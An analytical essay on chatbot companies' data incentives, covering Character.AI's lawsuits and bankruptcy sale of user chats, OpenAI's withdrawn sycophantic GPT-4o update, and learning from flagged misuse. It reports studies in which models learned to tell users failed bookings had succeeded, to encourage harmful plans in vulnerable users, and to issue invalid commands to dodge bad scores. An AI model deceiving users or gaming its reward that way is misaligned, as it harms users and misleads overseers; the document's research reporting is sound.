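Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the suit as the first chatbot harm case from a state. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the company tracked its US users by age group, including declared minors and children under 13, but did not verify anyone's age until late 2025. The passages on the number of accounts are blacked out in the published complaint, and a figure for minors became public only with the bankruptcy. According to Jones, Kentucky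 also alleges that the company used minors' personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model, concealed this, and failed to get parents' verifiable consent for children under 13.

Kentucky also relies on a *60 Minutes* report about Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old who died by suicide in November 2023. According to the report, she told the chatbots 55 times that she intended to kill herself, and the app neither alerted her parents nor sought other help. If that count is right, even a crude filter would have caught her statements, so the company either had no such filter or did not act on what it caught.

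The two complaints allege different motives. The Texas families argue that the company wanted children's data and accepted the harm. Kentucky mainly charges that the founders put "blitzscaling, product development, and future profits" ahead of safety. Blitzscaling is a start-up strategy of growing as fast as possible and tolerating waste and mistakes. Kentucky quotes an April 2023 interview in which Shazeer said that large companies worry about products that can say anything, while a start-up can move faster. He wanted to build the product and "launch as fast as we can". In Kentucky's account, training on children's disclosures was a further wrong, but not necessarily the reason safeguards were missing.

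### The company's answers

Character.AI told *60 Minutes* that it has "always prioritized safety for all users". It had added notices that the characters are not real people, and it filtered some harmful content. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 24 November and that it had begun to introduce age checks in the United States. Minors kept access to other features, including Stories, in which they choose a scenario for the characters to act out.

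Kentucky calls these measures ineffective. *60 Minutes* researchers logged in with a false age after the announcement and clicked past a suicide-help message to continue their chat. The company still gave up something substantial, because any minors who obeyed the rule stopped producing the long conversations that Wang had praised, and some of them presumably stopped using the app.

Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the company settled several of the families' lawsuits early in 2026. The company did not disclose the amount, according to a later article by Harrison Dupré. Garcia's case formally ended in October 2026. Because of the settlements, no jury heard the company's engineers explain under oath what they trained on and why. No court has therefore accepted or rejected the families' allegation about the motive.

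### The bankruptcy and the sale of the chats

Character Technologies, the company behind the app, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which allows a company to sell its assets under court supervision. In a court filing, it blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. By the company's own account, the business would have been unsustainable even without the legal trouble, Koebler reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026).

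Disney made the first offer, $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. Character.AI also offered its other assets for sale, including its models, training data and users' conversations. On 14 October the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia notified the court that they had an interest in the case. They described a test in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything the tester told it would stay between the two of them.

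On 27 October the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman. This independent expert advises the court on whether a company may sell personal data and on what terms. Character.AI argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. Judge Brendan Shannon at first encouraged an appointment without requiring one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The Trustee named Lucy Thomson as ombudsman on 18 November. North Carolina's attorney general, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), said the court ordered her to review any sale that involved accounts, chats or AI assets.

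The states had also asked for nine conditions on the use of the data, but the company's 48-page draft contract contained none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

On 14 November Character.AI chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. Hong (2026) sets out the terms in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. The bidder would pay $10 million in cash and take on some liabilities in exchange for the platform and the private conversations of more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million opened by declared minors. It would receive $350,000 if someone else bought the assets. The data included location information and the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged. The agreement did not restrict how the buyer could use or resell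 any of the data.

The risk scores are clearly misuse data, since they record which users the company considered a concern. They also show that the company could identify some risky users, although the filings Hong describes do not establish when it began scoring them or what it did about the results.

By 20 November the coalition had grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia. It argued that state law barred the sale of personal information, and especially of chats that users had written as minors. It asked the judge to exclude from the sale the most sensitive data and any models trained on it, citing past cases where the Federal Trade Commission had ordered companies to destroy such models. The company had wanted to keep the bidder's backer secret, but Judge Shannon let the auction go ahead only if the company named the backer. It was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

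At an auction on 1 December, Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid worth more than $32 million, and Disney won its licence for $20 million. The company announced the results the next day in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). About $24.7 million of the platform bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The sales still need approval from Judge Shannon, who has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

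The company denies that this is a sale of user data to a data buyer. It points out that the new owner will run the app and that existing users need their histories. It also promises that no under-18s' accounts or associated data will go to Smirks and Pangs. A day later, The News International still described minors' chats as part of the disputed transfer, but the company is the more direct source for the terms of its contract.

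The exclusion may still miss many children. For three years the company accepted whatever age users gave, so a 13-year-old who entered a false birth date counts as an adult unless a later check detected it. And if the company did train models on minors' chats, the buyer will get those models even though the chats are excluded from the sale.

### What the price reveals about the chats

Dividing each price by the number of accounts or users gives very different results.

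| Price | What the buyer gets | Accounts or users | Price for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.7 billion, Google, 2024 | Licence to the models, founders and other staff | About 20 million monthly users | $135 |
| $10 million, opening bid, 2026 | Platform, models and chats | 21 million US accounts | $0.48 |
| More than $32 million, winning bid, 2026 | The same without declared minors | 18.9 million US accounts | $1.69 |

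Each of these figures covers more than the chats. Google also got the founders, and the Texas families cite a newspaper headline that describes the $2.7 billion as the cost of bringing Shazeer back. In the bankruptcy sale, part of the money pays for the brand, the apps, the models and 58 contracts for servers and other infrastructure. The last two figures would also be lower if the division included accounts outside the United States.

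Counting the losses the buyer expects, however, would raise the estimate above $1.69 per account. Smirks and Pangs is taking over a business that recently lost more than $8 million a month. If it expects to lose another $40 million before the app breaks even, it must think the assets are worth at least $72 million, or $3.80 per account. An outsider who does not know the buyer's plans cannot tell whether $1.69 is too high or too low.

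We could not work out what the chats were worth to Character.AI in 2023 from their price in December 2026, even if we knew that price exactly. In the economic model's example, one session's data is worth $2.25 to a firm whose customers grow by 2% a month. If customers leave at 3% a month, it is worth $1. If the firm expects to close next month, the data is worth the 9 cents of profit it adds in that month. The same chat could therefore have been worth 25 times as much to the company when it was growing as it was just before the end.

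The circumstances of the sale would have depressed the price further. The company had to find a buyer within 50 days of filing, while 42 attorneys general argued that the sale was illegal. Anyone who bought the chats risked a later order to delete them. The AI developers who could have used them most may also have been the least willing to be seen buying teenagers' confessions. The price more than tripled in a single auction, which suggests that the opening bid was a poor measure of the chats' value.

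Much of the chats' value had already gone into training the models that Google licensed in 2024, so a buyer two years later gets only the training value that remains. The average value per record across a whole archive can also be far from the value of one more record.

The sale hints at how much buyers valued the chats. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for technology that came without any of them. At the opening bid's 48 cents per account, the declared minors' accounts would have been worth only about $1 million, less than four days of the losses the company reported when it filed. The buyer could easily give up that sum to calm the attorneys general.

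### Growth or data

Character.AI trained its models on customers' chats, according to both its investor and its own documentation. It is unclear whether minors' risky chats made the models better. Wang claimed that the product improved as more people used it, but she had money in the company, and nobody has published a comparison of its models with and without such data.

The company also could have acted earlier, since it needed no new invention to end open-ended chats for minors and introduce age checks in 2025. Its expected losses from these changes are unknown. Users who said they were minors held a tenth of its US accounts, though they may have accounted for a larger share of chat time.

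The Google deal allows a rough test of the link between data and enforcement. If Character.AI had tolerated risky chats for their training value, it should have become stricter after August 2024, when that value fell. One allegation by the Texas families is consistent with this. They say that around the time of the deal, before Garcia sued, the company stopped promoting the app in app stores as suitable for children under 13. But an age rating stops few children when they can enter any birth date, and a company about to do business with Google had other reasons to look more careful.

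The much bigger change, the end of open-ended chats for minors, came almost 16 months after the deal and followed several lawsuits. This timing fits a desire for users better than a desire for training data, because the data had lost much of its value long before, while the expected cost of keeping those users, p, had risen by the time the company gave them up. The timing is an imperfect test, since the company still used chats to adapt models built by others and may have needed time to build its age checks.

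The better-supported explanation is therefore that Character.AI put growth first and addressed safety late. It accounts for the haste Shazeer described, the free app and the years without age checks, and would do so even if the company had kept no chats. No published document shows anyone at Character.AI rejecting a safeguard because it would reduce the supply of data.

Growth and data were hard to separate at Character.AI, however. Andreessen Horowitz invested partly because it believed that more users would mean a better model. Whether or not that belief was correct, it made each additional user more valuable to the founders and so gave them more reason not to turn teenagers away. The data could have weakened enforcement in this way even if no manager was thinking about training sets.

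Character.AI's files could show how much the chats contributed. According to the states' filings, which Jones cites, the company told its proposed buyer that it had recorded the source of each model's transferred training data and which consents applied.

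## OpenAI's GPT-4o update: when user feedback made the model worse

Character.AI's investors expected that more conversations would produce a better model. In April 2025, OpenAI gave user feedback more weight in training ChatGPT, but the resulting model was worse and OpenAI withdrew it within days. A thumbs-up from a user the chatbot is harming looks like any other thumbs-up. A company that trains on it may later have to pay to undo the effect, so v in the economic model can be negative.

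### Four days in April

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates models like GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default. Engineers first train the model on examples of ideal answers. Then they have it answer prompts, score each answer with several reward signals, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals cover qualities like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

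The April update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past chats. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when the facts don't support it.

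A small increase in the weight given to user approval can make training reinforce flattery, even though nobody decided to reward it. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.71 to 0.69. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68.

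OpenAI's automated tests of the new model generally looked good. So did its A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version and the company compared their reactions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that OpenAI tested a handful of candidates this way. The winner, known internally as HH, was the one whose answers users preferred and that they were more likely to return to daily.

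The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. OpenAI writes that some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off" but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. But three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test that a model had to pass before release, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and now calls that decision wrong.

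The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Users soon complained of absurd praise. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also acknowledges more dangerous behaviour, such as fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the model as endorsing harmful ideas. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

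OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer, more cautious post three days later, it said that several changes may have contributed to the shift and that user feedback had "likely" amplified it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined HH blamed the weight it gave to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI has not published a comparison of the same update with and without the ratings, so how much the ratings contributed remains uncertain.

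### How one person's approval changes everyone's model

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her sister's text messages contain coded threats. In one answer, the chatbot agrees and offers to decode them. In another, it asks what else the messages could mean. She gives the first a thumbs-up and the second a thumbs-down. Her ratings record what she thought moments after reading. If she stops speaking to her sister a month later, the company's records may never show it.

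Training on her ratings makes the model that everyone uses a little more likely to agree with a frightened, confident user, even one who has never rated anything. This is a data externality: her ratings affect other users, and she has no reason to think about that when she clicks. It need not take many people to have this effect. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a few hundred pieces of feedback could durably change a model's behaviour, even when diluted with ordinary ratings.

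Experiments confirm that people often approve of answers that mislead them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those given a sycophantic chatbot came away about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In this and two related experiments, participants still rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

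*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs or decisions got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs. But approval was well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, often with signs of regret. Users therefore seem to penalise harm only when they notice it before rating. The study could not compare how the same users would have rated a different answer, so it does not show that the harmful content caused the approval.

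### The experiment that came first

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot to please its users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They had a small model that already had safety training talk to users simulated by other language models. The simulated users rated each conversation, and the researchers trained the model on the ratings and repeated the process.

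Within a few rounds the model was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal. In another setting it had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

Every simulated user in these runs rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy-style chats with as few as 2% of users doing so. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This happened even when the descriptions did not call the vulnerable users gullible.

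A company that looks only at average approval would count such a model as an improvement. Suppose 98% of users approve of 80% of their conversations before and after training, while approval among the other 2% rises from 50% to 95% because the model now tells them what they want to hear. Overall approval goes up from 79.4% to 80.3%. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the change in Williams and colleagues' 2% model.

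The researchers' attempts to fix the problem had discouraging results. Adding conventional safety data, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. But in the booking task, this filter stopped the model from lying, and the model began talking users out of their trips instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

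The experiment used no real people, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. There is also no public evidence that GPT-4o singled out vulnerable users. Its flattery was obvious to almost everyone, which helps explain why OpenAI withdrew the update so quickly. A version that flattered only one user in fifty might have stayed in use for months.

### How much of the blame belongs to ratings

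Later research suggests that a developer could discard all its ratings and still have a sycophantic model. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Before training on human preferences, the models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. However, these models learned from published data sets, while OpenAI's mistake seems to have been giving extra weight to ratings from a live product.

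Who does the rating also matters. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) distinguished agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. They found only a weak general preference for agreeable answers, but the differences were much larger for invalid claims about morality or relationships. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote for the better of two answers, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points. The margin was 3.4 points among paid crowdworkers and −2.3 among people recruited in five countries for their diverse values. The groups judged different conversations, so differences between raters may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result gives developers a reason to check which kinds of claim lead users to reward bad answers before training on their approval, and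 to give ratings on those claims less weight.

Developers can also reduce the influence of users' approval by training for other goals as well. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that was trained to predict which answers people prefer and to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the share that undermined users' judgement did not noticeably change. The other goals seem to have offset the bias in the raw ratings without correcting the behaviour.

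### Where feedback from use helped

Cursor, a program for writing code, has had much better results. Its Tab feature suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with one key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company retrains it on what users accept and reject. In a simplified version of their method, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25 and silence scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is a, the expected score of a suggestion is

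0.75a − 0.25(1 − a) = a − 0.25,

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when a is above 25%.

The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain came mostly from fewer interruptions. If users had accepted a quarter of the old suggestions, for example, the number they rejected would have fallen by about 28%.

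Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. But Composer also learned to avoid bad scores by deliberately issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor had been discarding examples that contained them. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. The filter in Williams and colleagues' booking task had created a similar loophole.

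Programmers can judge what they get better than the woman with the coded messages could, because they can run the code, and they delete it if it fails. But their immediate approval can still mislead. GitHub originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate for Copilot, a similar tool. In *The road to better completions*, GitHub says it realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so it began to measure how much of the accepted code users kept.

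### What negative value does to the incentive

A company that measures only engagement may put a positive value on data that makes its product worse. In the economic model's example, each risky session's data eventually costs the firm $1 in repairs and lost trust, but its managers look at usage figures and value the data at $1.50. They block 5% of risky sessions, when blocking 30% would be best for the firm itself. The mistake costs the firm about $310 a month, and the 250 extra sessions it tolerates cause $2,500 of harm.

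A firm that measures long-run quality has a private reason to keep such data out of training. It has much less reason to block the sessions themselves, because it can let them run and discard the records. If finding and removing a record costs 10 cents, the firm blocks 21% of risky sessions, compared with 20% if the data were worthless. Filtering protects the model, but users still have the harmful conversations. It also makes letting those conversations continue harder to defend, because a firm that can recognise a conversation as unfit for training can often do so in time to intervene.

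OpenAI had reasons to value the data highly. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that the company had trained GPT-4o heavily on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. This made the model popular, but early versions showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. Engineers kept relying on these signals in later updates despite warnings from some staff. If that account is right, the data helped OpenAI attract users but did little to make the model more capable.

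None of these accounts suggests that OpenAI tolerated dangerous conversations to collect ratings. It released HH because users liked it, so its motive was growth or customer satisfaction. OpenAI was also poorly equipped to remove the most harmful ratings. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, and were not yet searching chats for signs of self-harm or mental distress.

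### What OpenAI changed, and the dispute over its priorities

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to test for sycophancy before each release, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B test results look good. The last promise addresses the decision that went wrong in April. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. OpenAI also began to search chats for talk of suicide and to alert parents in some cases.

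Critics doubt that the April withdrawal solved much. OpenAI had gone back to a March version called GG, which chief executive Sam Altman counted among the updates that were too sycophantic. The company did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died.

By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, filed one of them in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged Raine from confiding in his family. He began talking to it about suicide in March, before HH was released to the public, so the four-day update cannot be the whole explanation. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long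 conversations.

Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told the Times that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI says that it wants "healthy engagement" and that it tracks whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. But when OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people for a month, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although this may be because unhappy people use it more.

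In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition. According to four employees, he warned in his message that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A better product could meet that goal honestly, but HH had also brought people back more often, so a team that judged its models by daily use alone would have had a reason to release it again.

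## Flagged conversations: how AI developers learn from misuse

Records of misuse can help developers improve safeguards, even though training on users' approval seems to have helped make GPT-4o worse. The best argument for tolerating some risky use is that developers cannot foresee every kind of abuse, so they have to release their systems, see what goes wrong and fix it. But if a developer could have stopped a session, the case for tolerating it depends on how much the developer would have learned by stopping it.

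### What OpenAI learned from GPT-3

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. OpenAI reported that by March 2022 it had detected and stopped hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse the model, many of them in ways it had not expected.

OpenAI had also found that limiting the length of GPT-3's answers had little effect on how often users broke the rules. It had set the limits because earlier propaganda campaigns relied on people writing long misleading texts by hand. The finding came after it let a small number of customers generate longer text. OpenAI came to believe that short posts could be the greater risk, because they can spread misleading content or draw attention to it. It could hardly have learned this without real customers, since the result depended on what they chose to write.

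But OpenAI learned this by first releasing GPT-3 to a limited group, not by ignoring abuse. It reviewed customers' planned uses and capped how much text they could generate, then dropped the waiting list once it was more confident that it could detect misuse and respond. OpenAI comes closest to describing toleration when it admits that it was slow to deal with some misuse for which it had no clear policy, but it lists this among its shortcomings, not its sources of useful data.

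OpenAI still holds that training on people's conversations makes its models safer as well as more capable. But for some business customers, it now plans to look for misuse while learning almost nothing from what they write. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system called Private Safety Processing, which searches for suspicious patterns across a customer's requests. The text stays on the customer's servers or under encryption keys that only the customer holds. If the system finds a problem, OpenAI's staff see the type of misuse and its severity, but not the text, unless the customer shares it.

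### When it pays to adopt first and learn later

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) gives a mathematical version of the case for learning from deployment. In the model, a planner who wants the best for society decides how widely people may use AI in each of two periods. Full use brings a benefit b per period, but the planner believes there is a probability µ that AI also causes damage d, which is larger than b.

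In this model, the planner can learn whether AI is harmful only by letting people use it. If AI is harmful and the planner allows a share x of full use in the first period, the planner has a chance x of discovering the harm. If no harm appears, the planner lowers µ, the estimated probability that AI is harmful. For example, a planner who starts with µ at 28%, allows half of full use and sees no harm will lower µ to about 16%.

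Suppose that the planner can withdraw AI after the first period. Full use then reveals the truth, and the planner continues only if AI turns out to be harmless. The expected value of this plan is

b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b,

where δ is the weight the planner gives to the second period. The plan is worthwhile if µ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). (Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the expression above gives a plus.) If b is 1, d is 4 and δ is 0.9, the limit is about 39%. A planner who could learn nothing would allow AI only if µ were below b/d, or 25%. At 28%, the planner expects to lose 0.12 in the first period, but accepts this because the chance of continuing with a harmless technology is worth 0.65.

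The answer changes if the planner cannot withdraw AI and must keep the first period's level of use. At 28%, full use in this case has an expected value of −0.23. The best choice is to allow about 42% of full use, which may reveal the harm while limiting the damage that would continue. A more optimistic planner, who would have adopted AI anyway, now has a reason to adopt it more slowly.

The argument also assumes that only real use reveals harm. If researchers can discover the harm in a laboratory, the planner need not allow more use in the first period to learn about it. Gans expects laboratory testing to work best where laboratory conditions resemble those outside, as with many physical products, and less well where AI changes how people behave. Fraud is hard to study in a laboratory because fraudsters adapt to whatever the developer does.

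The model's case for releasing AI depends on nobody knowing whether it is harmful, so it does not justify tolerating bank fraud, which everyone already knows is harmful (µ = 1). All the benefit of learning comes from stopping harmful use in the second period. A planner who discovered the harm and carried on would expect to lose 0.23, the same as a planner who had learned nothing. Likewise, a developer that studies misuse but does not act on its findings loses the benefit that was supposed to justify the risk.

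"Reversible" here means only that the planner can stop people from using AI, not that it can undo the damage from the first period. A developer can ban a fraudster, but the victim's savings may already be gone. If the developer has published the model's weights, it cannot even stop people from using the model.

Finally, Gans's planner counts everyone's losses, whereas the firm in the economic model expects to pay only $3 of every $10 of harm. Such a firm would be too willing to run experiments that put other people at risk. Gans also cites research finding that firms generally have less incentive than society to learn about AI's harms. The same firm could therefore take too many risks and study the results too little.

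### What a blocked attempt teaches

In the hypothetical case of the fake bank messages, the model's refusal prompted the staff-training story, which is the most useful part of the exchange for anyone building a safeguard. If the model had complied at once, the developer would have had only five fraudulent messages, which it could have generated itself.

A blocked attempt therefore teaches a developer a great deal, but not everything it might want to know.

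| What the developer wants to know | What it needs | Does it have to let known misuse continue? |
|---|---|---|
| What people ask for | The request | No |
| How people react to a refusal | The next request | No |
| What its filters miss | Records of conversations that it did not flag | No |
| Which accounts work together | Records of many requests | Sometimes, for a short time |
| What the misuse leads to | Evidence of the harm | Often |

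The abuse that filters miss is probably the most valuable of these, because a classifier trained only on abuse it has already caught learns little about the rest. In the earlier example of a million conversations, the low threshold missed 100 frauds. A reviewer who read 10,000 unflagged conversations at random would find only about one of them. It would be more efficient to read the conversations that scored just below the threshold. If 5,000 of those contained half of the missed frauds, the reviewer would find 50. The developer needs to keep the records and pay someone to read them, but it does not need to tolerate the frauds, because it did not know about them while they were happening.

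Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage by states and extortion with stolen data as examples. One request to summarise a company's staff list may be innocent, but 200 such requests from linked accounts probably are not. Until the developer detects the pattern, it is not knowingly tolerating misuse. After that, it could close the accounts at once or watch them for a few days to find others in the same group. Closing them at once does lose information, but this justifies only short delays in a few serious investigations, and the harm in the meantime could be severe.

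A developer usually can't learn what misuse leads to unless someone is harmed. Even then, it may learn nothing, because the victim of a fake bank message replies to the fraudster and not to the chatbot. With companion chatbots, the harm can unfold within the conversation. A developer that steps in when a user first shows signs of delusion will not see what the user would have written three months later. Developers therefore stand to learn the most from tolerating risky use when the person at risk is the user. Even then, they can learn without tolerating it, by studying cases they missed and observing how users respond when they intervene.

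In the economic model, if the records of a completed session are worth $1.50 to the firm and the refused request alone is worth $1.35, then v, the value the firm loses by stopping the session, is only $0.15. The firm then blocks 18.5% of risky sessions, compared with 5% if a refused request were worth nothing.

The case for toleration is stronger if blocked users move to models they run on their own machines, where nobody can learn from them. If four in five do so and cause the same harm there, blocking a session prevents only $2 of its $10 of harm. If toleration yields data worth $1.50 to the firm and $0.50 to others, with no business stealing, the value of the data offsets the harm that blocking would prevent, and the best policy is to block nothing. But if a refused request provides as much information as a completed session, toleration yields no extra data, and the firm should block 20%.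 Even with this much displacement, the argument for toleration depends on how much more information a completed session provides.

### How much real misuse improves a safeguard

OpenAI found a gap between academic tests and real abuse, which is good evidence that developers learn from real use which safeguards to build. The company reported that some tests measured only gender bias about occupations, while others labeled every kind of harmful text as toxicity. Its own classifiers covered hate speech, violence, harassment, self-harm and erotic content, which it had found to correlate with misuse and which existing tests could overlook.

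This is weaker evidence of how many real examples a developer needs once it knows what to look for. OpenAI did not report the classifiers' error rates or compare the classifiers with ones trained on other data. It also acknowledged that defining what such filters should catch is hard, that filtering can introduce its own biases, and that the people who label toxic text need protection for their mental health.

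Anthropic made a more specific claim in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), when it asked consumers to share their chats. It said sharing would make its detection of harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. Anthropic gave no figures and had an interest in persuading people to agree. Still, the claim is plausible, and the part about harmless conversations matters to whether developers tolerate risky use for the training data.

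A classifier needs to train on innocent conversations to learn not to flag them. To distinguish a drug charity's questions from a dealer's, it needs examples of both. In the earlier fraud example, only 8% of the flags at the low threshold were correct. If more data from ordinary users halved the false flags, and the classifier missed no more frauds than before, 15% would be correct and reviewers would have just over half as many conversations to read. A developer could get that improvement without tolerating any risky use, because all the extra data would come from people who had followed the rules.

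A developer can also get real examples of abuse from elsewhere. For example, the US clearing house helped OpenAI with its classifier for child abuse images. For text, a developer could pay red teamers to write misleading requests.

An experiment could measure how much tolerating misuse would improve a developer's misuse classifier. The developer would train one classifier on refused requests and the attempts that followed them, and another on the same records plus completed conversations. It would then test both on misuse from a later month. The developer would have a reason to let sessions continue only if the second classifier performed better. The completed conversations could be ones that its filters had missed in the past, so nobody would have to tolerate new abuse.

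### What companies may do with flagged chats

Anthropic lets consumers opt out of training, except for conversations that it flags for safety review. Under the privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, it will use flagged chats for "model improvement" to detect harmful content, enforce its rules or advance research on AI safety. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, has a copy of the policy.

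Anthropic's documents differ on which models it may train this way. In the July policy, the company says it separates flagged content from the user's ID and trains "trust and safety internal classification and generative models" on it. It may link the content to the user again to enforce its rules. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* similarly refers to "training models for use by our Safeguards team". A generative model for that team might, for instance, write new examples of abuse to test a filter.

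The training notice that lists flagged chats among Anthropic's data sources is broader. It allows the company to use these chats at several stages, from teaching a model the patterns of language to building safety tools, and does not rule out training Claude itself on them. The two narrower descriptions suggest that Anthropic uses flagged chats only for safeguards, but only an inventory of its training data could confirm this.

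Anthropic normally removes a deleted conversation from its systems within 30 days, but it can keep a flagged one for two years. But if the user allows training, Anthropic may keep ordinary chats in its training systems for up to five years, without the user's identity. Anthropic's earlier rules, *Data input controls and audit*, set the same limits for flagged consumer chats and their scores.

These limits stayed in place after Anthropic began training on consumer chats by default in 2025, a change covered in Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025). Before that change, a safety flag was one of the few ways a consumer's chat could become training data. It still is for users who opt out. Anthropic can therefore gain training data by flagging a conversation, whether or not it lets the conversation continue. If anything, this gives the company a reason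 to flag too many conversations, not to tolerate misuse.

OpenAI promises consumers who opt out that it will not train its models on their new conversations, and its help page makes no exception for flagged ones. The page does not specify whether "models" includes the classifiers that detect misuse. If a user who has opted out gives a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down, however, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* also lets the company keep content it has banned, or a banned account's data, after the user deletes it, and sets no time limit.

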